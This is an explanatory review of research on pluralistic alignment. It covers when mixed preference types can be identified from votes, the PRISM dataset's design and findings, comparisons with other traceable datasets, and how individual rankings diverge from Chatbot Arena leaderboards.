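The position paper proposes that papers on pluralistic alignment disclose the composition of subgroups, the posterior for preferences within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap, and how sensitive the results are to the assumed mixture of groups. Reporting this sensitivity is especially useful because the answer depends on the analyst's starting assumption wherever there is not enough information in the votes to determine it.

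### When anonymous comparisons are enough

Different groups' preferences can sometimes be recovered from pooled votes, so it is too strong to say in general that this is impossible "at any sample size". *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise votes on at least five responses almost always identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types. Five is plausible because five responses give ten pairwise vote shares for nine unknowns: four score gaps for each type, and the proportion of people who belong to one of them. Four responses give only six vote shares for seven unknowns. Counting alone does not prove the result, because nonlinear equations can have several solutions, so the paper uses algebraic geometry to show that there is normally only one.

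Pooled votes from a mixed population usually deviate from a single Bradley–Terry model, and the method relies on these deviations. If each type of voter follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the method can infer the types from the pattern of deviations.

The exceptions have measure zero, so types drawn at random would almost never be among them. They include Chidambaram and colleagues' equal and opposite camps. A population close to that case would produce votes close to 50/50 on every pair, so separating its types would probably take a very large number of votes. The theorem also assumes that the vote shares are known exactly. In practice, a developer would need many votes on all ten pairs of responses to the same prompt. A single population that departs from the Bradley–Terry formula could also look like a mixture of two types.

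The position paper's claim therefore holds when the subgroups are equal and opposite, or when analysts are unwilling to assume a formula for how people choose, but it does not hold for every conflict between two groups. Even when the types are identifiable, the developer learns only what each type prefers and how common it is, and may learn little from one vote about which type a particular person belongs to.

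### Two responses or three

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses. Suppose half the users score A, B and C at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half score them at −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise vote splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so B gets about 5% of the picks in the divided population and 33% in the indifferent one. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) makes the general point that the information in choices from sets of one size cannot be recovered from choices from sets of another size.

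A single set of three responses is not enough to show whether people disagree, because a united population that scored both A and C 2.3 points above B would produce the same picks. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics therefore requires the responses' features to vary enough from one set to another. It also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that people's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see, and that extreme tastes are not too common. If these conditions hold and the number of people is unlimited, one choice among three from each person identifies the whole distribution of tastes.

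EM-DPO alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training one model per type. It was tested on simulated users who each made one choice. The users had three personalities, of which P1 and P2 were exact opposites. The table gives each method's accuracy in predicting choices.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
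| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types and plentiful data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third response improved EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite personalities by about 7 and 3 points, but slightly reduced it for P3. Accuracy for the opposite personalities remained far below what was possible with known types. Part of the gain may be unrelated to identifiability, because a choice among three responses carries more information than a choice between two.

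Three responses may not be enough when there are more types. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which studies the extension of Bradley–Terry to full rankings. The result is that rankings of $m$ responses cannot identify every mixture of $k$ types if $m \le 2k-1$. In the *MoPLEx* example, half the people rank four responses A-B-C-D and half rank them B-A-D-C. A population split evenly between A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D would give the same results for every set of two or three responses. A ranking of all four would show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and so would two linked votes from each person, one on each of those pairs.

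In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than guessing at sorting rankings into three or four types. It could recover the types with longer rankings. Li and colleagues propose lengthening real rankings by generating extra responses and placing them at the bottom. A ranking model's output matched this placement for over 81% of the generated responses, but no annotator judged them, so the placement is still an assumption about what annotators would think.

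The limit in *MoPLEx* is compatible with the theorem about three responses because they concern different situations. Li and colleagues consider one fixed set of responses, and need only one unidentifiable mixture to prove their limit. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each person's weights stay the same across prompts, which lets them combine evidence from many different sets of three responses.

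Binary comparisons can also suffice if each person makes many varied ones. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number needed per person grows with the number of features in the reward model, which could be very large for a realistic model. They also ran EM-DPO on simulated users from four countries, with 32 linked binary choices per user. It reached 71 to 77% accuracy, close to the 70 to 78% achieved when the countries were known. But a single pooled model reached 68 to 75%, so separating the countries gained little.

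### What a dataset has to record

To make claims about individuals or groups, developers need more information about who made each judgement than they need to recover one ranking that everyone shares. For a shared ranking, *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that binary comparisons can work better than graded ones, especially when the grades are noisy.

**Linked identifiers.** Each judgement needs a pseudonymous identifier for the person who made it and, for claims about a named group, a record of whether that person belongs to the group. PRISM has identifiers, so it meets some of these requirements.

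Asking a person the same question again shows how firm their preference is, while asking them different questions shows which preferences go together. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, up to 64 repeat pairs per question, the same number of votes that allowed abstention, and 512 single votes were enough to reliably distinguish noise, persistent disagreement and lack of preference. Their general guarantee requires much more data, about 15,000 repeat pairs and 61,000 single votes for 95% confidence on one question when the quantities being estimated lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the data needed from each person by learning features that everyone's reward model shares. Even so, part of its error bound shrinks only when each person supplies more comparisons,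 however many people take part.

**Overlapping prompts.** If cautious people mostly ask about medicine and others mostly ask about films, their ratings may differ because of the topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) identify confounding by user-specific factors as a persistent challenge for reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A dataset can include both prompts that people write themselves and a common set of prompts and responses that everyone judges. Some training methods depend on this overlap. For example, the unanimity method of Shirali and colleagues needs a vote from every user type on the same pair.

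Estimating a group's preferences separately requires enough people from that group. If a group is evenly divided and 25 randomly chosen members each vote once, the estimated vote share has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 people. Collecting more votes from the same people helps little when their views are firm. If ten people from this group each vote 100 times, they supply 1,000 votes but only ten independent opinions. For groups too small to support their own reward model, Park and colleagues describe a trade-off between the variance from fitting a model to little data and the bias from using the judgements of people with different preferences.

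## What does the PRISM dataset keep traceable?

PRISM stores a participant's ID with every rating, so analysts can sort its judgements by person or by group, which single anonymous votes do not allow. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) built it in late 2023 with 1,500 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They filled in a survey and then talked to chatbots, which took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Since 104 people completed only the survey, all the ratings come from the other 1,396.

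### The survey and the conversations

The survey asked for age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no preset list would fit every country. They also described their values in a few sentences and wrote a "system string", a set of instructions for a chatbot to follow in every conversation. They used sliders to show how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them.

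Participants largely agreed on how important some of these qualities were. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Ratings for value alignment varied more, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. In a free-text box for other qualities, some participants asked for a model that sounds human, while others wanted one that does not pretend to be human.

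In the second stage, participants were meant to hold six conversations, two of each type:

- **Unguided:** any subject at all.
- **Values guided:** something important to the participant or representative of their values.
- **Controversy guided:** something people in their community, culture or country would disagree about.

The participant wrote an opening prompt and received up to four responses, each from a different model drawn at random from a pool of 21. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two alternative responses at each further turn, and the participant rated those too. Afterwards, the participant rated that model on the qualities from the survey, said how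 much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote feedback on the whole conversation.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses. Only the opening turns compare different models, and the published counts imply that they account for about 30,000 of the ratings, fewer than half. The other 38,000 or so come from later turns, where both responses come from the same model and the scores are closer together.

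Kirk and colleagues chose scores over simple picks because an analyst can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. Scores also record how strongly a person prefers one response to another, which pooled votes don't show. But scores are harder to compare between people. Many scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and a 70 from one participant may mean the same as an 85 from another. An analyst can rescale each participant's scores to a common mean and spread, but this also removes any real difference in how satisfied people are overall.

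### Questions that the links permit

| Level | What an analyst connects | A question this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's ratings and survey answers | Do people choose responses for the qualities they said were important? |
| Group | Ratings and a shared characteristic, such as region of birth | Do people born in different regions rank the models differently? |
| Population | Ratings from a census-matched sample | Which single model would have the highest average rating in the US? |

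Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities individuals called important in the survey and the qualities they said had driven their choices. They suggest several explanations. For example, someone who cares about safety may never have raised a topic where it mattered, or may have found none of the responses safe. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot assume that a person's stated preferences will predict their choices. Because PRISM links each rating to an individual, the later PRISM-X study could also fit models to returning participants' own ratings.

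PRISM includes UK and US samples for studying the preferences of national populations. Prolific matched these samples to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender. The match was imperfect, so Kirk and colleagues also selected rebalanced subsets of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. In these subsets, the share of each combination of age, ethnicity and gender is within about 7 percentage points of the census figure. The UK subset still has too few people over 65, and the US subset has too many white people. The two national samples make up nearly half of PRISM, and the rest of the participants were recruited under separate quotas for other countries. An average over all 1,500 people therefore does not represent the world or any other defined population.

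### Who raises which topics

In the first case study, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different people start different conversations. They converted each opening prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and automatically grouped similar prompts. This produced 22 topics that covered 70% of the prompts. For each topic, they used regression to estimate how much the probability of raising it changed with gender, age, ethnicity, religion, region of birth and conversation type.

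Conversation type strongly affected what people talked about. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and unguided ones about recipes, travel or popular culture. With conversation type held constant, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

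Because of these differences, some of the variation in ratings between groups could come from their topics, a confounder discussed in the previous section. But the groups' topics also overlapped a great deal. Among small clusters of nearly identical prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People in such clusters still preferred different responses, so topic choice does not explain all of the disagreement.

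### How model rankings shift

The second case study ranked the 21 models by combining participants' ratings. To limit the influence of topic, it used only opening turns and only a balanced set of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, each with equal numbers of the three types. The ranking method imagines someone moving at random from model to model, with moves towards a model more likely if it tends to win direct comparisons. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from model $i$ to model $j$, the scores $s$ are the long-run shares of time spent at each model, which satisfy

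$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\,T_{ij}$$

A model therefore gains more from beating a strong rival than from beating a weak one.

The ranking depended on what people talked about. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The ranking also differed by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa.

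The regional shifts are weaker evidence than they seem. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance could move a model several places. The reported shifts are also the largest in each subset. The largest of 21 changes will often be large even if region has no effect. The results do show that a ranking from about 100 people is unreliable, whichever population they come from.

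Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to data from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the Arena data, and some open models, including Zephyr-7b, did significantly better. The difference could come from the people, the topics (Arena users ask more about coding and practical tasks) or the incentives of a paid study. Style may also matter, since longer responses and those ending in a question scored higher in PRISM, while refusals scored lower. But the style features the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

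### One model chosen for everyone

The third case study tests what happens when one group of people chooses a model for everyone. In each simulated trial, a group of participants selected the model its members rated highest on average, and everyone then had to use that model. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a national census-matched sample. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues then calculated how well the chosen model served the whole sample and, separately, women and non-binary people, non-white people and people under 45.

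The PRISM paper uses two measures of welfare. Mean rating is the average score that people gave the chosen model. Mean choice is how often people rated that model highest when it was one of the models answering their opening prompt. The paper compares ways of selecting the group by the whole distribution of outcomes over many trials. One way is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level of welfare.

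In the US sample, larger groups made better choices than smaller groups. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people appeared to make better choices for the population than representative groups did, but those choices left non-white people worse off.

The result for the white groups seems paradoxical, but a hypothetical example shows how it can arise. Suppose three quarters of a population is white:

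| | Mean rating, white people | Mean rating, non-white people | Mean rating, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 56 | 68 |
| Model B | 68 | 64 | 67 |

A white group sees a four-point lead for A and will usually choose it. A representative group sees a lead of only one point, so sampling noise will often make it choose B. The white groups therefore produce a slightly higher average for the population, but whenever they choose A over B, non-white people are eight points worse off. A very large representative group would always choose A, so the white groups' advantage on this measure exists only because the groups are small. Better sampling cannot remove the harm to the minority while the aim is to maximise the population average, because A has the higher average.

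No model exceeded 45% on mean choice in the US sample. Even when people chose between the best model and only three others, they preferred one of the others more than half the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 45% figure does not establish it. A model chosen at random would win about 25% of four-way contests, so the best one was well ahead of chance. People with identical tastes could produce the same figure. In the four-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, if everyone scored the best model 0.9 points above each of its three rivals, they would choose it 45% of the time. The model's responses also vary in quality from prompt to prompt, which would lower the figure even among people who agreed completely. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the same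 people consistently prefer other models.

### Having the labels and having enough data

PRISM's profiles let researchers divide the ratings by religion, age, region and many other characteristics, but the resulting groups may be too small to study. Wu and Bodhwani point out that each added characteristic reduces the number of respondents behind an estimate, so a finer group is informative only if enough respondents remain.

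PRISM has 487 Christian participants, 31 Muslims, 5 Hindus and 4 Sikhs. If these were random samples and each person voted once on an evenly divided question, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for Christians and 18 for Muslims. The Hindu and Sikh samples would be too small for a useful estimate. Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Six age bands, two genders and the nine regions with at least 50 people make 108 groups, averaging 14 people each. When Kirk and colleagues tried to match the census more closely, they noted that a sample of 300 would need 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and that they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add.

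The regional labels can also make PRISM's coverage look broader than it is, because findings about Africa or the Middle East are mostly based on people born in one country. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were born in Israel.

PRISM gives each participant an ID, but the data on each person are sparse. The median participant held only six conversations. Each conversation opens with four responses, which give six pairwise comparisons, so six conversations give 36 comparisons between models. The 21 models form 210 possible pairs, so a typical participant never compared most pairs directly, and rated only about 14 of the models. To predict a participant's other preferences, an analyst has to assume that people who agree on some models will agree on others. PRISM also does not ask participants to judge the same responses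 twice, so it does not directly measure how consistent each person is.

### Other limits of the design

Participants chose their own prompts, which makes the conversations more realistic but means two people rarely judged the same responses. The clusters of similar prompts help separate differences in taste from differences in topic, but they cover only questions that several people asked.

The participants were all English-speaking online crowdworkers. Nearly two thirds were white, and 59% had a university degree. About 99% of the text is in English. Paid participants may also behave differently from ordinary users. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some participants scored an offensive or provocative model highly because they would find it more entertaining to keep talking to that model.

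The models date from 2023, so their rankings have little value for choosing a model now. The ratings may still be useful for studying disagreement, but only about the kinds of responses those models produced. Developers had trained many of the models to avoid certain opinions, and participants could not express a preference for a response that no model offered. The researchers also instructed the models to keep their responses to around 50 words. Most responses were longer, and the overall average was 89 words, but a separate technical limit cut some off mid-answer. PRISM therefore contains little evidence about preferences for long or detailed responses.

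Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that the lack of variety among the responses is a serious problem. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss and every response offers secular advice, their choice cannot show whether they would have preferred a response that drew on their faith. Linking the choice to a detailed profile of the user does not help, because the user was never offered that comparison.

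To test this, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening prompts and had a language model choose the response that best matched a given set of values. These values varied from traditional to secular, and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression, two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The researchers then trained models on the language model's choices. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses matched the target values little better than the untuned models did, winning close to half of their comparisons. When the researchers replaced those responses with sets of four that one model had written together, when instructed to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%.

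The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so its errors affected both. The test is therefore a fair way to compare sets of responses, but it does not measure how well the trained models would satisfy real people. It also covers only two dimensions of values, so PRISM could still contain useful information about other preferences, such as tone or willingness to state an opinion.

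### How other traceable datasets compare

Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, addresses several of these limits. It has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English, from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three deliberately varied responses together, and the researchers added a default response from a Llama model. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICES, which contains judgements about safety. In its DICES-350 part, every rater assessed the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

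The table compares these datasets with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, the pooled dataset from the distributional preference learning experiments.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of judgement | Choice between two responses | Score from 1 to 100 | Choice among four responses | Answers to 16 safety questions |
| People | 115 | 1,396 with ratings | 3,603 | 104 after quality checks |
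| Judgements traceable to individuals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 | 350 |
| Several people judge the same prompt | No | Only by coincidence | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | Everyone judges every conversation |

Community Alignment is better suited than PRISM to studying how one person's choices relate to each other, because it has about four times as many conversations per person. Its shared prompts also let analysts compare people on the same topics. Annotators explained their choice in words for 44% of comparisons. But a choice among four responses does not show how strongly someone preferred the winner, and the dataset covers only five countries. It also cannot be used to rank many competing models, as PRISM was.

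DICES-350 has the most complete overlap between raters, so differences between their ratings cannot come from differences in what they saw. The linked profiles are much less detailed than PRISM's, covering only race or ethnicity, gender and age group, and all the raters were in the US. Raters assessed whether a conversation was safe rather than which response they preferred, so the data cannot show what an individual wants from a chatbot. Safety experts labelled the same conversations, so the public's ratings can be compared with a shared standard. The expert label differed from the raters' majority view in 34% of cases, mostly because the expert considered a conversation unsafe and the majority did not.

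Even with complete overlap, small groups remain a problem. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 raters spread equally over 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which would put only ten people in each group, however many conversations they rated.

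## How far do individuals depart from the pooled ranking of models?

In PRISM, even the best single model for the US sample won fewer than half of its contests, but that figure does not measure how far individuals' rankings differ from the pooled one. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using votes from Chatbot Arena.

### Personal rankings from Arena votes

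Of the 13,383 users in the dataset, the researchers kept the 115 who had voted on at least 25 pairs of models. These users wrote an average of 59 different queries each. The researchers used each user's votes to rank up to 20 models, leaving out any the user had never compared, and then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this personal ranking and the global one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

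They did this once with Bradley–Terry scores and once with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.55 and 0.75 | −0.32 and 0.90 |
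| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is misleading for most users. They consider Bradley–Terry more sensitive than Elo, which they suspect smooths each user's ratings towards the aggregate. Users' true divergence from the aggregate would then be larger than the Elo figure.

Smoothing probably does not explain why users' personal Elo ratings agree with the global order. A user's ratings depend only on that user's votes, and every model starts with the same rating, so smoothing pulls the ratings towards equality and cannot create that agreement. If users' votes were unrelated to the global order, the mean Elo correlation would be close to zero.

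A likelier explanation is that the two methods score models with few comparisons differently. With the study's settings, a model that wins its only comparison against an equally rated opponent gains 16 Elo points, too few to lift it above a model with a long record of wins. Bradley–Terry scores fitted by maximum likelihood have no upper limit for a model that never loses, so a single win can put a model at the top of a personal ranking. The Bradley–Terry result may therefore be due more to fitting scores to a few dozen votes than to differences in taste.

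### How much noise alone would lower the correlation

Fifty-nine comparisons among 20 models give each model about six appearances. A user with only 25 comparisons saw each model two or three times. Rankings from so few votes contain a lot of chance variation, and this lowers their correlation with any other ranking. The standard formula for the effect, known as attenuation, is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{personal}}\,R_{\text{global}}}$$

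where $R$ is a ranking's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that would persist if the same people voted again. The formula is exact for scores with independent errors and approximate for ranks.

Suppose every user has exactly the same tastes, so the true correlation is 1, and the global ranking is perfectly reliable. If the personal rankings have a reliability of 0.2, the expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. This is almost the same as the Elo result, even though the users' tastes are identical.

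Nobody knows whether 0.2 is the right reliability for these users. A rough calculation gives 0.2 if the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each model appears six times. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the reliability would be 0.35 and the ceiling about 0.59, so an observed 0.43 would leave some room for real disagreement.

Noise lowers the expected correlation for every user, so the mean would stay too low even with more users. The study's confidence intervals measure how precisely it estimated that mean and do not account for this bias.

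Chance could also explain the users whose rankings seem to oppose the global ranking. If 115 users ordered 20 models at random, their correlations with the global ranking would have a standard deviation of 0.23, and the lowest would typically be around −0.55. The lowest Bradley–Terry correlation in the study was −0.547. With 20 models, a single user's correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the many non-significant results are weak evidence that users disagree with the ranking.

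### Separating noise, topic and taste

A split-half test would measure the reliability of a user's ranking directly. An analyst randomly divides one user's votes into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If that correlation is $r$, the estimated reliability of a ranking from all the votes is $2r/(1+r)$. For example, a correlation of 0.11 gives a reliability of 0.2, and correcting for this raises the Elo figure from 0.43 to 0.96. A correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67 and a corrected figure of only 0.53, which would be good evidence that individuals depart from the pooled ranking.

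A reliable departure can still come from topic, as with PRISM's ratings, for example when someone only asks for code. Different tests hold different things constant:

| Test | Held constant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Split one user's votes in half | The person and their usual topics | Noise in the personal ranking |
| Show one user the same responses again | The person, prompt and responses | The person's inconsistency |
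| Compare a user with a pooled ranking for the same topics | The topic | Departure that topic does not explain |
| Show different users the same responses | The prompt and responses | Differences of taste, once an analyst subtracts each person's inconsistency |

Gârbacea and colleagues looked for systematic differences between users by training a neural network to predict a user's model ratings from the topics and writing style of their queries. On 18 users held out from training, the network's average error was lower than that of the average ranking, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry ratings. Noise would not be predictable, so the result suggests that some of the variation between users is real. However, the researchers also chose the network's design by its performance on those 18 users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users. The result also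 does not show that users differ in taste, because the network may have relied on differences in the topics they asked about.

Other analyses of Arena votes compare model rankings across tasks and languages. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that rankings vary substantially between prompt categories, with sharp divergences in mathematics and data processing. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that rankings fitted separately for each language or language family predict votes better than the global ranking does, while task-specific rankings do about as badly as the global one. The two findings about task are compatible, because small changes in score can reorder closely matched models without much affecting how well a ranking predicts votes. The language effect may also reflect how well each model writes in each language, not only users' taste.

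*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* also reports that the global ranking gives the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes. This figure alone is weak evidence that people disagree, because people with identical tastes would produce a similar figure if most of the models were about equally good.

Repeated judgements would improve the pooled ranking too. Gölz and colleagues showed that a single vote from each user cannot always reveal which model has the highest average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many times each user must compare the same two models on the same task. The number depends on $\Delta$, the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. It grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$ if an analyst estimates each user's utility gap by maximum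 likelihood, limits the estimates to the possible range and averages them. This is because limiting the estimates cuts off overestimates near the top of the range but doesn't change underestimates.

One of their better methods uses a different estimate for a model that wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}, \quad H_0 = 0$$

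Again, $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. Five wins out of five give an estimate of $2.28/\kappa$, whereas unlimited maximum likelihood would give infinity. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats needs to grow only with $\log(1/\Delta)$. Halving the gap between models adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas the simple method needs about four times as many as before. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth in the worst case.

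The result assumes that $\kappa$ is known and that repeated votes are independent. Existing data fall well short of the requirement. An Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user, counting all votes and not only repeats.

### Room for personalisation

The room for personalisation is the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistently that person chooses. This gap limits how much a developer could improve predictions by learning about the individual.

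Repeated judgements can measure consistency, but the repeat rate is not quite the ceiling on accuracy. A person who picks their usual favourite 90% of the time will make the same choice twice in 82% of cases ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), yet a perfect predictor would be right 90% of the time. If $s$ is the average repeat rate and the repeats are independent, the best possible accuracy lies in the range

$$s \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

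For someone who repeats 82% of their choices, this range is 82% to 90%. If a pooled model predicts 70% of that person's choices, personalisation could add at most 12 to 20 percentage points.

The Arena correlations with the global ranking do not measure how much personalisation could help. Someone who chooses at random will have a personal ranking unrelated to the global one, but no model could predict their choices better than a coin toss. A user who only asks for code may also have an unusual ranking, but a pooled reward model may still predict their choices correctly because it takes the prompt and responses as input.

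### How users test models for themselves

Many users try models on their own tasks instead of relying on a leaderboard, a practice known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way and 86% had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The paper also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. It concludes that users personalise both the prompts they try and the criteria by which they judge the responses.

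They then simulated both kinds of personalisation on 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks. A language model rewrote each problem to suit one of four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Other language models compared the responses from that user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow. If only one response passed the benchmark's correctness tests, it won automatically. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the prompts without adding anything about the user.

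The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on one of the benchmarks.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Personalised prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while neutral paraphrases changed little. The effect varied between pairs of models. Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose from about half to at least 90% for three of the four users, but results for two Qwen models of different sizes shifted much less.

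With the original prompts, the simulated judges saw the same pairs of responses for every user, and GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1% to 91% across users. With personalised prompts, it ranged from 43% to 77%. In this comparison, the invented users disagreed less when their prompts described what they wanted. This fits Kirk and colleagues' suggestion that a model can infer some of a person's preferences from the prompt, which would leave less to gain from personalisation.

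The experiment does not show how much real users disagree. The researchers wrote the four user descriptions themselves, and the rewritten prompts differed from the originals in length, constraints and requested style all at once. Six graduate students checked the simulated judgements on 32 comparisons and agreed with the language models 89% of the time on the original prompts. The reversals, however, depend on the judgements made with personalised prompts. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons of that kind, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive.

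### Pluralistic leaderboards

If groups of users have different favourite models, a leaderboard could place at least one of each large group's favourites near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to do this.

In one hypothetical population, 60% of users rank six models a-b-c-d-e-f and 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard follows the majority's order, so its top three are the minority's three least favourite models. A second hypothetical population has exactly the same pairwise vote shares, and therefore the same leaderboard, but every user's favourite is among the top three.

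Their remedy is a condition called local stability. Let $W_k$ be the top $k$ models on the leaderboard. The list is locally stable at $k$ if, for every model $a$ outside it,

$$\Pr_u\big[u \text{ prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k\big] \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking has to meet this condition at every $k$. In the 60/40 population, the top two can be a and b, because the 40% who would prefer f are fewer than half. At $k=3$ the limit is a third, so a, b and c fail, while a, b and f pass. The condition protects only groups that are large enough and agree on a missing model, so it guarantees nothing to an individual with unusual tastes or, in a top three, to any group smaller than a third of users.

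To find such a list, the mechanism selects models in rounds. Each round starts with a lottery over small sets of models, designed so that no outside model appeals to too many of the users who don't yet have a model they like. The mechanism draws one set from the lottery. Sampled users then compare models to check whether their favourite in this set is at least as good as their favourites in other sets drawn from the lottery. Users for whom this holds in more than about a quarter of the draws count as satisfied and drop out. The remaining users determine the next, smaller set, so a minority that the early rounds ignored gains influence later. To produce a full ranking, the mechanism builds lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them.

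The number of comparisons per user grows in proportion to $k$, apart from logarithmic factors. The full bound also includes a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted estimation error. This factor is 400 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Arena users averaged fewer than three votes each in the 2024 dataset, so a leaderboard would probably need a panel of committed participants to run the mechanism as designed.

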